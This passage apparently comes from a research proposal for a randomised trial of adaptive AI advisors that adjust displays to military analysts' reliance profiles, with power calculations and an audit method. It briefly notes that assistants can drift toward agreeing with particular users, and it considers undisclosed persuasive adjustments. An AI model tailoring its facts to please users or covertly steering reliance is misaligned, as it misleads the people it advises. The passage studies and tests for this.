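- Behaviour-based adaptation: the advisor chooses among displays using the analyst's own record, and tells the analyst what it changes and why.
- Trait-based adaptation: the advisor chooses among the same displays using the questionnaires, with the same disclosure.
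- Someone else's profile: the advisor chooses among the same displays, but uses the profile of a randomly selected officer. Half of this group get a behavioural profile and half a trait profile.

Officers in the three adaptive groups would know that the profile might be another officer's, but would not learn whose it was until the end. Each comparison answers a different objection:

| Comparison | What it tests | Result that would count against adaptation |
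|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-based adaptation and uniform advice | Whether adapting beats the best single display | Final decisions are no better |
| Behaviour-based adaptation and training | Whether teaching people works as well | Training does as well or better |
| Behaviour-based adaptation and someone else's behavioural profile | Whether the adjustments have to suit the person | A stranger's profile works just as well |
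| Trait-based adaptation and someone else's trait profile | Whether the questionnaires add anything | A stranger's questionnaire works just as well |

Training needs its own randomised group because the West Point study couldn't show that training caused the cadets' lower over-reliance. The stranger's profile is necessary because pauses and counter-explanations might help anyone who gets them. If they do, an adaptive advisor could beat uniform advice even if its profile of the officer were useless.

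In the swapped design that Swaroop and colleagues used, everyone in the control group gets the wrong assistance. This makes the contrast with the personalised group twice as large as random profiles would, because a random profile suits some people by chance. But if the personalised group does better, the reason may be that the wrong assistance harmed the control group. Assigning profiles at random keeps the overall mixture of displays the same and changes only who gets which display.

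### What to measure

The trial would measure over-reliance, under-reliance, accuracy, time per case, skill without the AI and errors that reach the commander.

A test should measure both reliance rates because an intervention can improve one while worsening the other. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people answered reasoning and estimation questions with one of three safeguards, such as a permanent disclaimer or highlighted uncertain words. All three reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions but generally did not make reliance more appropriate. Some participants became more confident after relying inappropriately.

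Measuring reliance properly requires knowing the analyst's answer before they see the advice, but asking for that answer changes how people use the advice. The trial could therefore ask for it in a random quarter of cases, equally often in every group.

Testing the analysts without the AI on the last day would show whether they had kept their skill. Researchers would also count the wrong recommendations that the commander approved and the right ones that the commander rejected or never received. Compensation would fail if the commander's extra deference cancelled the analysts' gain.

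The total error rate, including planted errors, should match that of the real advisor and be the same in every group, because too many planted errors could make officers sceptical. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people made diagrams with an AI rigged to fail 10, 30 or 50 percent of the time, and those who saw more errors used it less.

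This is one reason the trial has to last for weeks. If an analyst gets 20 recommendations a day for 20 working days and a fifth are wrong, the analyst sees 80 wrong recommendations, which is close to the 100 images that airports needed for a first indication.

### How many officers it would take

Suppose the trial should be able to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups. If analysts' over-reliance rates had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, this would be a difference of 6 points. The number of people needed in each group is about

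n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² ≈ 175.

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size (80 percent power). Hunter and colleagues suggest testing their drills on about 150 medical students in three groups. By the same formula, groups of 50 could reliably detect only differences of about 0.56 standard deviations or more.

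The trial needs more analysts if they work in teams, because analysts who share a commander tend to become alike. If a tenth of the variation in results lies between teams, a group with teams of five needs 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4 times as many analysts, or 245. Five groups would then require 1,225 analysts and 245 commanders. A staff college could spread the trial over several years' courses. Because the stranger's profile group is split in two, comparisons with either half could still reliably detect only differences of about 0.37 standard deviations or more.

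The researchers should name the most important comparison in advance, because testing many comparisons makes false positives more likely. A good choice would be behaviour-based adaptation versus uniform advice with training, because an army would most likely be deciding between these two.

### Why claims about traits are harder to test

Supporters of trait-based adaptation have to show that a display helps people with one trait more than people without it (statisticians call this an interaction), not just that it helps on average.

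Suppose a counter-explanation improves results by 0.375 standard deviations for officers high in attachment anxiety and by 0.225 for officers low in it. The average effect is 0.3, and the interaction, which is the difference between the two effects, is half as large at 0.15. A study of 350 people, split into two groups of 175, is enough to detect the average effect. Detecting the interaction would take about 16 times as many people, or 5,600.

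*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) derives the figure by assuming that the interaction is half as large as the average effect. With N people and a standard deviation of σ, the estimate of the average effect compares two halves of the sample and has a standard error of 2σ/√N. The estimate of the interaction compares differences among four quarters and has a standard error of 4σ/√N. With half the effect and twice the error, the ratio of effect to error is a quarter as large. Because the error shrinks with the square root of N, restoring that ratio takes 4² = 16 times as many people. With 350 people, the chance of finding the interaction would be 10 percent, and a significant estimate would on average be more than three times too large.

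How much larger the sample must be depends on how the effect differs between groups. If the counter-explanation helped anxious officers by 0.6 and did nothing for the rest, 350 people would be enough. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* likewise bases its recommended sample sizes on whether an effect shrinks, disappears or reverses in the second group.

A small interaction may not change what the advisor should display. In the example, everyone benefits from the counter-explanation, so everyone should get it whatever their anxiety score. The score is useful only if some officers would do better with a different display.

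Suppose, then, that half of officers over-rely and half under-rely, and that getting the right adjustment instead of the wrong one improves an officer's results by 0.6 standard deviations. A stranger's profile would pick the right adjustment half the time. The advantage of using the officer's own profile depends on how much more often it is right:

| How often the officer's own profile picks the right adjustment | Advantage over a stranger's profile (standard deviations) | Officers needed per group |
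|---|---|---|
| 53% (a trait that correlates .1 with reliance) | 0.018 | About 48,000 |
| 60% (a trait that correlates .3 with reliance) | 0.06 | About 4,400 |
| 80% (a fairly good behavioural record) | 0.18 | 485 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 175 |

The traits that researchers have studied so far mostly belong in the first row. No army should run a trial with 96,000 officers to look for an advantage of 0.018 standard deviations, which would be too small to be worth having. But a smaller trial could still show whether the advantage is large enough to matter. With 175 people in each group and no difference between their averages, the 95 percent confidence interval would rule out an advantage of more than about 0.21 standard deviations. The third row shows that testing behaviour-based adaptation would take larger groups than the proposed trial has, even if the record of behaviour were fairly accurate.

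### Testing the advisor itself

Some of the proposed tests can be run without officers. An auditor could give the advisor the same case several times, changing only the tone of the operator's message. For the unidentified aircraft, an anxious message might read "I keep worrying that I've missed something. Is it hostile?" An avoidant one might read "I'll decide this myself. Just give me your assessment." A neutral one would simply ask for the assessment. None of the messages should contain information about the aircraft.

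The advisor may word its answers differently, but the facts, the probability and the recommendation should stay the same. Software could compare these if the advisor also recorded them in a fixed format. The auditor should also send the neutral message repeatedly, because a language model can give different answers to the same message by chance.

Peh and colleagues' simulations show how sensitive a model can be to its input. In one task, the model mostly handed a decision back to the person responsible for it. When two sentences that hinted at what to notice were removed, the model recommended a course of action itself in seven or eight runs out of ten.

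A few comparisons that show no change would prove little. After five, the true rate of change could still be as high as 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. To be as confident that the rate is below 1 percent, the auditor would need about 300 comparisons with no change, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is also about 0.05. The auditor would have to repeat the audit whenever the model changed. The audit should also cover the advisor that gives uniform advice, because assistants can drift towards agreeing with particular users even if nobody designed them to adapt.

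Officers in the trial know about the adjustments, so an advantage over uniform advice would show that compensation can work openly. To test whether disclosure weakens the benefit, researchers could add a group who agree beforehand to undisclosed adjustments and learn the details only afterwards. If compensation worked only in this group, it would depend on concealment, and the military would have a strong reason not to use it. If disclosure halved a benefit of 0.3 standard deviations, detecting the loss would take about 700 people in each group.

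The last check is that no adjustment makes people follow more wrong advice. This matters most for sceptics, whom the advisor is trying to persuade. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment with 46 physicians and a language model that cited sources. When physicians judged that a source supported the model's answer, they adopted 77 percent of the correct answers that would have fixed their mistakes, compared with 34 percent without such support. But they resisted only 35 percent of the wrong answers that contradicted their correct ones, compared with 92 percent without it. The researchers did not assign the supporting sources at random, so other differences between the questions may explain part of these gaps.

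No trial can prove that an adjustment never leads sceptics to follow more wrong recommendations, but researchers can set a limit in advance. Suppose sceptics follow 10 percent of wrong recommendations under uniform advice, and the army will tolerate at most 13 percent. If the adjustment made no difference, confirming that the rate stayed within the limit would take about 1,240 wrong recommendations in each group, with 80 percent power and a 5 percent risk of wrongly passing the adjustment. That figure assumes every decision is independent, but one officer's decisions tend to resemble each other, so the real number would be several times higher. If the rate exceeded the limit, the army should drop the adjustment even if it raised average accuracy, unless commanders had already decided how many extra wrong approvals they would accept in exchange for fewer wrong rejections.
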